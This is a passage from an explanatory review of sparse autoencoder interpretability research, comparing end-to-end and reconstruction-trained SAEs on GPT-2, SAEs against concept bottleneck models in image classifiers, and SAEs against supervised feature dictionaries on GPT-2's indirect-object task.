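The end-to-end SAE needed about 28 latents per token, and the local one needed 69. At layer 10, they needed 62 and 163. When the researchers instead matched the SAEs at roughly 40 active latents in layer 6, the loss rose by 0.228 with the local SAE and by 0.099 with the end-to-end one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably help it catch up.

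Some of this advantage is expected, because the end-to-end SAEs were trained on almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. Braun and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. But training on the model's output means that output can no longer serve as the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) still uses output divergence as such a check, measuring how much the model's predictions change when its activations pass through the sparse features.

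### How similar are the learned directions?

Braun and colleagues matched each atom with the closest atom in another dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On average, atoms from the plain end-to-end SAE had low similarity to their closest matches in the local SAE, and some had no close counterpart.

Two plain end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different directions from each other, so many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. These results therefore don't show that end-to-end training finds the features GPT-2 really uses. The local and downstream SAEs were much more consistent across seeds in these experiments, although the ordinary SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained also varied with the seed.

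The downstream SAE was much closer to the local one. Many of its atoms had a good match in the local SAE, but a separate group pointed in very different directions.

In some groups of latents, the downstream SAE seems to represent much the same contexts as the local SAE, but with broader features. In one group at layer 6, the downstream SAE had latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while the local SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "directed by". Two neighbouring groups predicted words that start a new thought, such as "However" and "Finally". They contained 22 downstream latents and 75 local ones, including one that specialised in baking recipes.

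Layer 10 has a clearer example of features that only one objective selects. Braun and colleagues found 593 local latents, but only 2 downstream latents, whose atoms pointed away from the direction of greatest variance, which is almost exactly the direction of the massive activation at the first token. At other positions, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with one taken from unrelated text. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other direction among the 30 with the most variance. The local SAE had used hundreds of latents to track a value that GPT-2 barely uses at those positions. That value is a real-model example of the nuisance feature in the worked example, although the 593 latents were under 2% of those that ever fired.

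The researchers also compared automated interpretability scores for about 200 latents from each local and downstream SAE. When the SAEs had similar L0, their average scores did not measurably differ at any of the three layers tested. When they damaged the model's output by similar amounts, the downstream SAE scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The local SAE had about twice as many active latents in this second comparison, so the downstream SAE's higher scores probably come from its sparsity rather than a better choice of features.

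### Do the features have more influence on the output?

If end-to-end training finds the features that matter most to a model, pushing an activation along their directions should change the output more than pushing it along the directions of features trained to reconstruct activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this on the SAEs from Braun and colleagues. They added the directions of latents that were inactive in a passage to the layer 6 activations at various strengths, and measured how much the predictions changed.

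The plain end-to-end features had the least effect. Local features had somewhat more effect than downstream ones for small pushes, but the gap narrowed for larger pushes. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including many that real activations rarely take. They compared SAEs with about 30 active latents each, which they note may be unfair because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the output with the same number of active latents. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that training on the output finds the features that most affect the model.

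Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tried a different way of favouring influential features. They kept the ordinary reconstruction loss and changed how a TopK SAE chooses its active latents. Their motivation was that two errors of the same size can differ a thousandfold in their effect on GPT-2's predictions, depending on direction. Instead of the largest latents, their *gradient SAE* keeps those with the highest values of

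score = z · (1 + γ · |slope|)

Here z is the latent's size, and the slope is how quickly the model's prediction loss changes as the activation moves along the latent's atom. They set γ to 100,000. Average slopes in their dictionaries were only about 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the added term is typically two or three times as large as the plain one.

In the earlier example with only one active latent, reconstruction kept the nuisance (size 3) over the label feature (size 1). If the nuisance has a slope of zero and the label feature has a slope of 0.00003, their scores are 3 and 4, so the gradient SAE keeps the label feature. Training updates only the latents that were kept, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards influential directions.

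With 32 active latents at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE degraded the model's predictions slightly less than a TopK SAE and had fewer dead latents (34% against 43%). The larger difference was in steering. When Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations, the probability of the tokens it points towards rose, on average, more than five times as much for gradient SAE latents as for TopK latents. The strongest latents in the two SAEs had about equal effects, but fewer of the gradient SAE's latents had no effect. Three human raters found the two kinds of latents similarly interpretable and rated plain end-to-end latents slightly lower.

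The slope depends on the model's loss, which depends on the actual next token, so the gradient SAE has some information about that token when it chooses its latents, even after training. This could explain part of its small advantage in preserving predictions. It would less easily explain the steering result, since steering uses only the atoms.

### Output loss as a finishing step

These 2024 experiments used small models and treated output training as an alternative to reconstruction. Later work mostly uses it as a short second stage. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and then on squared error and KL divergence together for the last 25 million. The combined loss was

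½ · (‖h − ĥ‖² + a · KL)

where a rescales the KL term in every batch so that both terms have the same size. In his tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this kind of fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the damage that the SAE did to the model's predictions.

On Gemma, the short fine-tune took about half as long as training on both terms from the start. It matched or beat that training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. With 160, training on squared error alone was about as good as the full end-to-end run. These results make the large advantage reported for end-to-end training in 2024 look less general. Karvonen also suggests that ReLU SAEs, the kind Braun and colleagues used, have more room to improve because their L1 penalty shrinks the latents.

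Google's researchers have since made limited use of the method. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs on squared error first, then fine-tuned "a select few" with an added KL term.

### Different features, or fewer of them?

There is stronger evidence that output training reduces the number of latents an SAE needs than that it finds better features. Karvonen attached a small correction to the output of a finished SAE and trained only that correction on the model's output. Each latent still fired on the same inputs with the same strength, yet the correction achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and slightly adjusts the language model around it, which also recovers much of the lost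 performance. When Karvonen combined different fixes, they helped little more than one fix alone. They were apparently all correcting the same simple error in the reconstruction, and most of that correction doesn't require new features.

Training SAEs on the model's output from the start probably does change the features. In Karvonen's comparison, SAEs trained end to end preserved the model's predictions about as well as the others but scored notably lower on several tests with labelled concepts, such as whether changing a few latents could alter one fact about a city without altering others. Karvonen suggests that the features may be closer to the model's real computations but more tangled, or that training on consecutive tokens from the same text may have hurt them. The second explanation is hard to accept as stated, because the SAEs in his from-scratch comparisons all received the data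 in the same order.

Ordinary SAEs can also preserve a model's output about equally well while learning different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference SAE, but only 29% of its latents had a strict match in the reference.

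Testing which objective recovers the right features requires data whose true features are known. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built artificial data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. They then used a final linear layer that amplified some directions up to 100 times more than others. Squared error on the output scores therefore gives the most amplified direction 10,000 times the weight of the least amplified one. Undoing the amplification before training removes this imbalance without losing any information.

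When the known features were simplest before the amplification, undoing the amplification raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84. When they were simplest in the output scores, training on those scores gave 0.84, and undoing the amplification lowered the similarity to 0.48. Xiao and Wilson used squared error on output scores, not KL divergence, and looked only at a network's last step. In that setting, weighting errors by their effect on the output changes which features an SAE finds, but the SAE finds the true ones only if they are simple in the output.

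## Do the two methods find the same concepts in image models?

The evidence so far suggests that the two methods mostly find different concepts. An SAE's latents usually contain much of the information in a CBM's concept units, but few individual latents behave like individual concept units. Rocchi and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training both methods on the same activations. Klotz and colleagues instead compared SAE latents with human labels, then edited the images to see whether the latents changed.

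### Concept cones

In the CBMs that Rocchi and colleagues trained, each concept unit takes a weighted sum of the activation and squashes it to a score between 0 and 1. The list of weights w is the concept's direction. An SAE's directions are its atoms d. Neither concept scores nor latents can be negative, so the paper looks at everything a method can build by adding up its directions in nonnegative amounts. This set is the method's *concept cone*:

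cone = { α₁·d₁ + α₂·d₂ + … + α_N·d_N, with every α ≥ 0 }

The cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (1, 1) but not (1, −1), which would need a negative amount of (0, 1).

The paper's hypothesis is that a good SAE's cone should contain, or nearly contain, the CBM's cone, and that each CBM direction should be expressible with only a few SAE atoms. The CBM's cone doesn't have to contain the SAE's, because an SAE also learns features that aren't on the CBM's list of concepts.

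### Five measures of agreement

*Coverage* tests the hypothesis directly. For each CBM direction wᵢ, the researchers find the nonnegative mix of atoms ŵᵢ that comes closest to it, with a penalty for using large amounts. Coverage is the share of the directions' squared length that these mixes capture:

coverage = Σᵢ ‖ŵᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²

*Direction match* finds the CBM direction that correlates best with each atom and averages over all N atoms. *Activation match* does the same with firing patterns, comparing a latent's values zⱼ across all images with a concept unit's scores cᵢ:

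direction match = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(dⱼ, wᵢ)|

activation match = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(zⱼ, cᵢ)|

The mean of these two is the *alignment* score. The paper also uses softer versions that average over the 20 closest concepts instead of taking the best one.

*Linear predictability* fits a linear map from all the latents to all the concept scores. If C is the table of concept scores, Ĉ the predictions and C̄ the average scores, then

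R² = 1 − ‖C − Ĉ‖² / ‖C − C̄‖²

To measure *top-20 agreement*, the researchers pair every latent with the concept it correlates with most. For each image, they compare the concepts paired with the 20 strongest latents to the CBM's 20 strongest concepts. They score the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the lists are identical.

### Results for trained and untrained SAEs

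Rocchi and colleagues froze three backbones and attached an SAE and a jointly trained CBM to the same layer of each. Two of the backbones, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), were trained as classifiers, and the third, DINOv2, was trained on images without labels. One dataset was CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, with 168 of its attributes as concepts. The other was ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes, with 3,545 concepts labelled by a vision-language model. In both datasets, a majority vote gave every image in a class the same concept labels.

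The main experiments used TopK SAEs with twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions and about 0.5% of those latents active. For ResNet-50, that means 20 active latents out of 4,096. Random baselines have scored surprisingly well in language models, so the researchers also tested SAEs with random weights. Each cell below gives the result for the trained SAE first, then for the SAE with random weights.

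| Backbone and images | R² | Top-20 F1 | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.65 |
| ViT, birds | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.75 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.87 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.91 |
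| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.87 |

On bird images with ResNet-50, the latents together predict the concept scores almost perfectly, but hardly any single latent looks like a concept unit. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

The baselines for the R² of 0.96 are high. An untrained SAE reaches 0.85, and a trained SAE reaches 0.71 when predicting the scores of a CBM with random weights. With 8,192 latents, R² on birds rises to 1.0000, even when only about 10 latents are active per image. The standard CUB training set has 5,994 images, and a regression with more inputs than images can usually fit any target exactly. The paper mentions no held-out images for this test, so overfitting may explain some of the R² on birds.

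The low alignment score is also hard to interpret, because it averages over latents rather than concepts. An SAE with a perfect latent for each of the 168 bird concepts would still score only about 0.10 if its other 3,928 latents were no better than those of the untrained SAE. On the top-20 lists, the trained SAEs did about as well as guessing, since picking 20 of the 168 concepts at random gives an average F1 of 0.12.

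ImageNet is a better test because its training set has over a million images, so a few thousand latents can't memorise the concept scores. The gap in R² between trained and untrained SAEs is wide. Picking 20 of 3,545 concepts at random would give an F1 of about 0.006, far below the 0.14 for ResNet-50. The alignment score also has more room to rise, since a ResNet-50 SAE with a perfect latent for every concept would score nearly 0.9, but the actual score was 0.21. Training therefore gives the SAE much of the information the CBM uses, but spreads it over different units.

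### How the information can match when the units don't

In the earlier example, the SAE has one latent for each of 200 bird species. Since a bird's concept labels depend only on its species, a linear map can compute every concept exactly, with an R² of 1. The "black wings" concept is the sum of the latents for all the black-winged species. But if 40 of the species have black wings, the crow latent has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the concept, because it is zero for the other 39.

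Real SAEs aren't this tidy, but the ResNet-50 and ViT backbones were trained to classify these species, so an SAE can easily pick up species information. The high R² on birds could therefore mean that the CBM and the SAE both encode species, even if the SAE learned nothing about wings.

Rocchi and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct latents that each respond to every concept, with a slight preference for one. A linear map recovers all the concepts exactly from these latents, but the best correlation between a single latent and a concept shrinks towards zero as the number of concepts grows.

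Someone with concept labels could recover "black wings" from such an SAE by fitting a regression on its latents, but someone looking through the latents one at a time without labels would probably never find it. This matters because the main reason to use an SAE is to find concepts without labels.

### Why random directions cover more

Untrained SAEs have much higher coverage in every row of the table. The three colour arrows from the superposition example show why. They are spaced evenly around a circle, so nonnegative mixes of them can reach any point in the plane, and their coverage of any set of concepts is 1. If the arrows were bunched into a narrow wedge, their mixes could reach only the points inside it.

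Random atoms are spread out like the colour arrows. These SAEs have twice as many atoms as dimensions, so a cone of random atoms has an even chance of filling the entire space. Untrained SAEs probably fall short of full coverage mainly because of the penalty on large amounts. Trained atoms cluster around the directions of real activations. Rocchi and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each cone covers the other's atoms. Random cones covered 51% to 63% of the trained atoms, while trained cones covered 10% to 45% of the random ones.

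High coverage is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the CBM's concepts. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reading all the measures together.

### Reading a concept and rebuilding an activation

Comparing CBM weights directly with SAE atoms can also mislead, because the weights are used to read a concept from an activation, while the atoms are used to rebuild the activation. The two directions can differ even when both methods have found the same feature.

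Suppose black wings add (1, 0) to an activation and a forest background adds (1, 1). An ideal SAE has these two directions as its atoms. A CBM trained to detect black wings has to ignore the forest, so its best weights are (1, −1), which give 1 for black wings and 0 for forest. The cosine similarity between the atom (1, 0) and the weights (1, −1) is only 0.71. If the two features were 30 degrees apart instead of 45, it would be 0.5.

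Coverage has the same problem. The weights (1, −1) lie outside the cone spanned by (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the closest point inside it is (1, 0), so the ideal SAE has a coverage of 0.5. The three colour arrows, which have nothing to do with birds, would have a coverage of 1.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in real image classifiers. They controlled whether a concept appeared in an image, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, so they knew how the concept changed the activations. The weights of a linear classifier separated images with and without the concept better than a simpler direction, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. But the simpler direction was closer to the true change in every convolutional layer of the network they studied most closely.

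SAEs contain both kinds of direction, because the encoder weights detect a feature and the atom reconstructs it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between encoder weights and atoms, with lower similarity for latents that overlap more with others. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-9B and well below that on Llama-3.1-8B. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that it isn't clear which of the two is the feature's "true" direction. It would be fairer to compare CBM weights with encoder weights.

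This confound probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Activation match doesn't depend on directions, since it only measures whether a latent and a concept unit respond to the same images. For the ViT on ImageNet, activation match was 0.34 and direction match was only 0.07, which is consistent with direction match understating the agreement. But 0.34 is still far from a one-to-one match.

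Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, have a different objection. Ordinary similarity counts all directions equally, including those that don't affect the answer. They instead compare a CBM direction q with an atom d using

similarity = qᵀ·F·d

where F gives more weight to directions that change a classifier's answer, averaged over inputs that the classifier is unsure about. They then look for contradictions, which they call *frustration*. For example, two named concepts might go together while some SAE feature goes with one and against the other, which suggests that the list of concepts is incomplete.

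The test used 887 photographs of gulls and terns. Adding the concept "solid wing pattern" to a CBM that had only "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" reduced the frustration between those two concepts under the task-weighted measure, but not under the ordinary one. The evidence on real images is weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 from ten overlapping training splits. The task-weighted measure also treats the CBM's reading weights as if they were reconstruction directions. Still, the result shows that the amount of agreement between the two methods depends on whether the comparison takes the task into account.

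### Sparsity, dictionary size and type of SAE

Allowing more active latents improves some measures and worsens others. With 8,192 latents on ResNet-50's bird activations, Rocchi and colleagues raised the number active per image from about 10 to about 290. Coverage rose from 0.15 to 0.84 and activation match from 0.03 to 0.07, while direction match fell from 0.074 to 0.062. They say that top-20 agreement improves too, but in their bird results for ResNet-50 it fell from 0.099 to 0.074. They recommend a middle range, apparently 1% to 5% of latents active.

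Larger dictionaries have a similar effect. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, increasing the number of latents from 2,048 to 16,384 raised R² from 0.65 to 0.84 and coverage from 0.03 to 0.94, but lowered activation match from 0.21 to 0.12. The paper puts the best compromise at about twice as many latents as dimensions, but this depends on how reliable the measures are. Coverage tends to rise with any larger set of directions, and match scores can fall just because there are more latents to average over.

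The paper also compared six types of SAE on birds. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had the best alignment on all three backbones and the highest coverage on two (on ResNet-50, about 0.73 compared with 0.25 for TopK). Archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must be mixtures of real activations, had slightly better top-20 agreement on two of the three backbones. No type had an alignment above 0.14, so the choice of SAE doesn't close the gap.

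The CBM's training method had a small effect on alignment. With a TopK SAE on bird images, alignment was 0.061 for a jointly trained CBM and 0.051 for sequentially and independently trained ones. Only joint training lets the task shape the concept units, so the task objective may have moved them slightly closer to the SAE's latents.

Depth mattered more. On ImageNet, R² rose from 0.18 after ResNet-50's first stage to 0.78 after its last, which fits the earlier argument that the two objectives agree more near the output. Later layers also have more dimensions, and so more latents, which probably explains some of the rise.

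### Searching for each human label

Klotz and colleagues start from each labelled concept and search for latents that match it, so thousands of unrelated latents can't lower the score. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their concepts were all 312 bird attributes in CUB and the 80 object labels in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

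Because a concept can split across latents, they let up to three stand for it. Their procedure treats each latent as simply on or off:

1. List the images that have the label, such as "spotted breast".
2. Choose the latent that best picks out these images, counting false alarms more heavily than misses.
3. Cross off the images it has found, and choose another latent for those that are left.
4. Stop after three latents, or when another one no longer improves the F1 score of the whole group.

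Suppose six images have the label. One latent fires on four of them and no other images, for an F1 of 0.80. Another fires on the remaining two and on one unlabelled image. The group counts as active if either latent fires, so it is active on all six with one false positive, for an F1 of 0.92.

This works when a concept splits into kinds, such as spotted thrushes and spotted woodpeckers. It doesn't help with the paper's example, where "striped belly" splits into stripes and bellies. Both latents would have to fire to indicate a striped belly, so a rule that accepts either one would count every bird with a visible belly as having a striped one.

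The *MATCHScore* is the average F1 over all concepts. The researchers correct it for chance using an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per concept in one bird SAE, half of the attributes still needed five or fewer.

Linear probes trained for each label on the same CLIP and DINOv2 outputs served as an upper bound. On birds with CLIP, every SAE scored well below the probes, whatever its type or size. The CLIP outputs contained the label information, but no small group of latents isolated it. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet in the comparison with CBMs. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because probes learn from the labels what threshold separates present from absent, while a latent counts as "on" whenever it is above zero.

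Some latents did not represent the concepts they were matched to. For "orange upperparts", the latents responded mostly to birds with orange underparts, so they matched the colour but not its location. The latent for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. For "purple underparts", none of the four most strongly activating images had the attribute. Very few birds in the dataset do, and ignoring a rare feature adds little to the reconstruction error.

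### Changing one thing in the image

A latent can match a label without representing the concept, as with the tennis scenes. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one respect. For 2,933 bird pairs, an image-editing model changed a single attribute, such as a breast from solid to spotted, and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. For 2,534 COCO pairs, it removed one kind of object. People checked every COCO pair, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check of the unflagged bird pairs, reviewers rejected about 11%, so a small part of the bird test uses faulty edits.

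If an SAE has latents for spotted and solid breasts, the edit should switch the first group on and the second group off. The researchers measure this with

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the latents for the added attribute, counting +1 when the group switches on and −1 when it switches off. Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. For COCO, where edits only remove objects, Δ_add is zero. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both sets.

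With TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird activations, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. On COCO, matching levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and beyond that the response to edits declined for three of the four types of SAE. Across all the COCO SAEs, the matching score for groups of latents barely predicted how well those groups responded to edits.

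A plausible reason is that large dictionaries have room for narrow latents, such as one for a species that usually has a spotted breast. This latent matches the spotted-breast label well, but it may stay on when the edit removes the spots, because the bird still looks like the same species in every other way. A larger dictionary would then contain more of these near-substitutes for the matching procedure to choose.

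The decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on DINOv2's activations for bird images were an exception, responding best to edits at the largest sizes. The number of active latents also matters. With 1,024 latents on CLIP, 16 to 32 active per image gave the best balance between matching labels and responding to edits.

The latents were also not perfectly selective. When an edit changed one bird attribute, the groups matched to other attributes should have stayed the same, but they switched on or off 21% of the time. Imperfect edits may account for some of these changes. For COCO objects, the rate was 12%. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low.

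These results show that enlarging an SAE's dictionary does not reliably add a particular concept. Kulkarni and colleagues instead add units directly for the concepts a user wants but the SAE lacks.

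## What happens in a language model when the right features are already known?

For one small language task, researchers know in some detail which features the model uses. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model produces that name in 2022. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used this knowledge to build a dictionary from labels, then tested how close SAEs come to it.

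### Three attributes of a sentence

The answer depends on three attributes. The *indirect object* is the name that occurs once (Mary), the *subject* is the name that occurs twice (John), and the *order* is which of them comes first.

GPT-2 processes these attributes with attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Early heads detect that "John" is repeated. Later heads pass on John's name and position, which keeps a final group, the *name movers*, from attending to John. The name movers then copy the other name to the end of the sentence. The right name's log-probability is on average 3.3 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name roughly 27 times as likely.

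### A dictionary made from averages

Makelov and colleagues gave every value of every attribute its own feature. For "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged an attention head's activations over all sentences where this is true and subtracted the average over all sentences:

u(object = Mary) = average(h, when the object is Mary) − average(h)

The dictionary then rebuilds any activation from three features:

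ĥ = average(h) + u(object) + u(subject) + u(order)

Changing Mary to Mike takes one swap:

edited h = h − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Mike)

Suppose the overall average is (2, 1), the average for Mary is (3, 1) and the average for Mike is (2, 3). Subtracting the overall average gives the features (1, 0) for Mary and (0, 2) for Mike, so swapping Mary for Mike turns an activation of (3.5, 1) into (2.5, 3). Anything else the activation contains, such as the subject's name, should stay the same.

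The researchers generated the sentences from templates, so they didn't need to label them by hand. Plain averages work here because the three attributes vary independently. When attributes tend to occur together, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features at once by least squares. They also prove that if no linear classifier can detect an attribute in the activations, its features shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, so labels alone can't create a feature that the activations don't contain.

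Unlike a CBM, this dictionary makes no predictions of its own and leaves the model unchanged. Its directions rebuild activations, as SAE atoms do, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between directions that read activations and directions that rebuild them, which complicated the image comparison.

### Testing the dictionaries

The researchers put the labelled dictionary and the SAEs through three tests, usually changing a whole group of attention heads at once.

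- **Sufficiency and necessity.** If the reconstructions are sufficient, the model can still do the task when they replace the activations. If they are necessary, the model should fail when it gets only the average plus the reconstruction error, average(h) + (h − ĥ).
- **Sparse control.** The true edit takes the activations from a sentence that really contains Mike and puts them into the run on the original sentence. A dictionary's edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as after the true edit. With an SAE, the researchers could remove latents active on the original sentence and add latents active on the changed one, up to a fixed number. A search picked the ones that brought the activation closest to its target.
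- **Interpretability.** An F1 score measures how well the sentences that activate a latent match an attribute value, such as "the subject is John", or a simple combination of values.

The labelled dictionary passes the interpretability test by construction. It also did well on reconstruction, and its swaps agreed with the true edit more than 80% of the time, except for the subject. There, making no edit often agreed with the true edit almost as well, so the test couldn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

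SAEs trained on the task's own sentences gave worse but usable reconstructions. They could edit the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but needed more feature changes than the labelled dictionary did. SAEs trained on general web text did much worse. They often needed 32 or more changes, and sometimes 32 were not enough. Some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction, though the aim was to change only one attribute. Baseline task SAEs, whose atoms stayed fixed at random directions during training, gave about as much control as the general SAEs.

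Yet both kinds of SAE had many latents that were easy to interpret. One fired when the indirect object started with "E", and on ordinary web text it fired before words starting with "E". Interpretable latents were evidently much easier to find than a few latents that could change one attribute.

### Better SAEs, and some extra help

A month later, the same researchers decided that they had been unfair to SAEs. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), they trained the task SAEs more carefully and added gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. With edits that exchanged only two latents, gated SAEs came close to the labelled dictionary's accuracy, although the edits removed more of the original activation. TopK SAEs with three active latents did better in most cases. In the final version of the original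 paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) therefore call the newer task SAEs "competitive" with supervised features.

This is a substantial correction, but the SAE results benefited from the known attributes. For the gated SAEs, the researchers chose the sparsity penalty and stopping point that brought edited activations closest to the true ones. For the TopK SAEs, they set the number of active latents to the number of attributes. The search could also use the target activation to choose which latents to change, whereas editing with the labelled dictionary requires only the old and new names. When the researchers instead chose latents by how well each matched the attribute, the edits got noticeably worse. The title of the workshop paper on this work, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, therefore slightly overstates the result.

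Among SAEs trained at the same location, sparsity predicted good edits better than how much of the model's performance the reconstruction preserved.

Two further experiments suggest that the training text also matters. In one, GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two latents of a task SAE matched the true edit 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. In the other, a small model trained on children's stories had to recall an animal and a sport that a character loved. Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs, a newer type, trained on the general stories. Changing as many as eight latents didn't match the effect of changing the labelled features, so a newer type of SAE is not always enough when its training data is general.

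### Feature occlusion

At one location in GPT-2, the query of a name mover head in layer 10, the SAEs missed an attribute that the model was using. The query is the vector that the head uses to decide which words to attend to. It encodes both names, and removing either one changes the model's preference for the right answer by about 0.5 on the log-probability scale. But the indirect-object features are slightly longer than the subject features.

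The SAEs learned latents for most of the indirect objects but almost none of the subjects, which Makelov and colleagues call *feature occlusion*. To rule out poor settings as the cause, they varied the dictionary size and sparsity penalty widely and trained on 100,000 sentences, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order. The table shows results for the best sparsity penalty. A name counts as found if some latent matches it with an F1 of at least 0.5.

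| Latents in the SAE | Indirect objects found | Subjects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

A shortage of latents can't explain this, because the labelled dictionary covers both sets of names with about 500 features. The sparsity penalty still makes features compete within each input, as in the earlier example where only one latent could be active. An objective based on the model's output would give little advantage to either name, since the two affect the answer about equally.

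Makelov and colleagues then tested whether size was responsible. They subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object feature from each activation and trained new SAEs on the result:

new h = h − α · u(object), with α between 0 and 1

As α rose, the SAEs found fewer indirect object features and steadily more subject features. The subject features hadn't changed, so the larger features must have kept the SAEs from finding them. This is the clearest experimental evidence that reconstruction can select features by size rather than by importance to the model, as the variance argument predicts.

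Something besides size probably also makes occlusion worse in GPT-2's activations. The researchers built artificial activations by adding pairs of random features whose average lengths matched those in GPT-2. SAEs again found the longer features more easily when a match required an F1 of 0.9, but the difference shrank at lower thresholds and eventually disappeared. In GPT-2, the difference was enormous even at 0.5.

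### Over-splitting

The order attribute has only two values, so two latents should be enough, but the SAEs at the same location often used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups barely overlapped and had no clear meaning. SAEs trained with different random seeds or different data split the attribute in ways that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the pattern.

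Makelov and colleagues call this *over-splitting* and reproduced it with artificial data. They placed two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred at opposite points, each at distance 2 from the origin. An SAE with two latents learned one for each cloud. But an SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random latents had a lower total loss than the best two-latent solution at every sparsity penalty they tried, even with unlimited data, so the loss itself favours splitting in this case.

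This is probably because knowing which cloud a point belongs to reveals very little about its position. The squared distance from the origin to a cloud's centre is 4, while the average squared distance from the centre to a point in the cloud is 100. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the point, and extra latents can reconstruct some of that scatter, even though someone with labels wants only to identify the cloud.

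Editing can still work despite over-splitting. If a sentence activates just one of ten latents for its order, replacing that latent may be enough to change the order in that sentence. But removing the order attribute everywhere would require finding all ten.

Delisle and Tan describe a related kind of splitting along GPT-2's dominant direction. A vector of (8, 0) could come from one atom along (1, 0) with a latent size of 8, or from two atoms along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a latent size of 5. The two atoms rebuild the vector equally well because their second coordinates cancel, but their latent sizes add up to 10 instead of 8, so a penalty on latent sizes favours the single atom. In the two-cloud example, splitting lowers the loss even with such a penalty, so the penalty wouldn't prevent it.

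### Larger SAEs and other tasks

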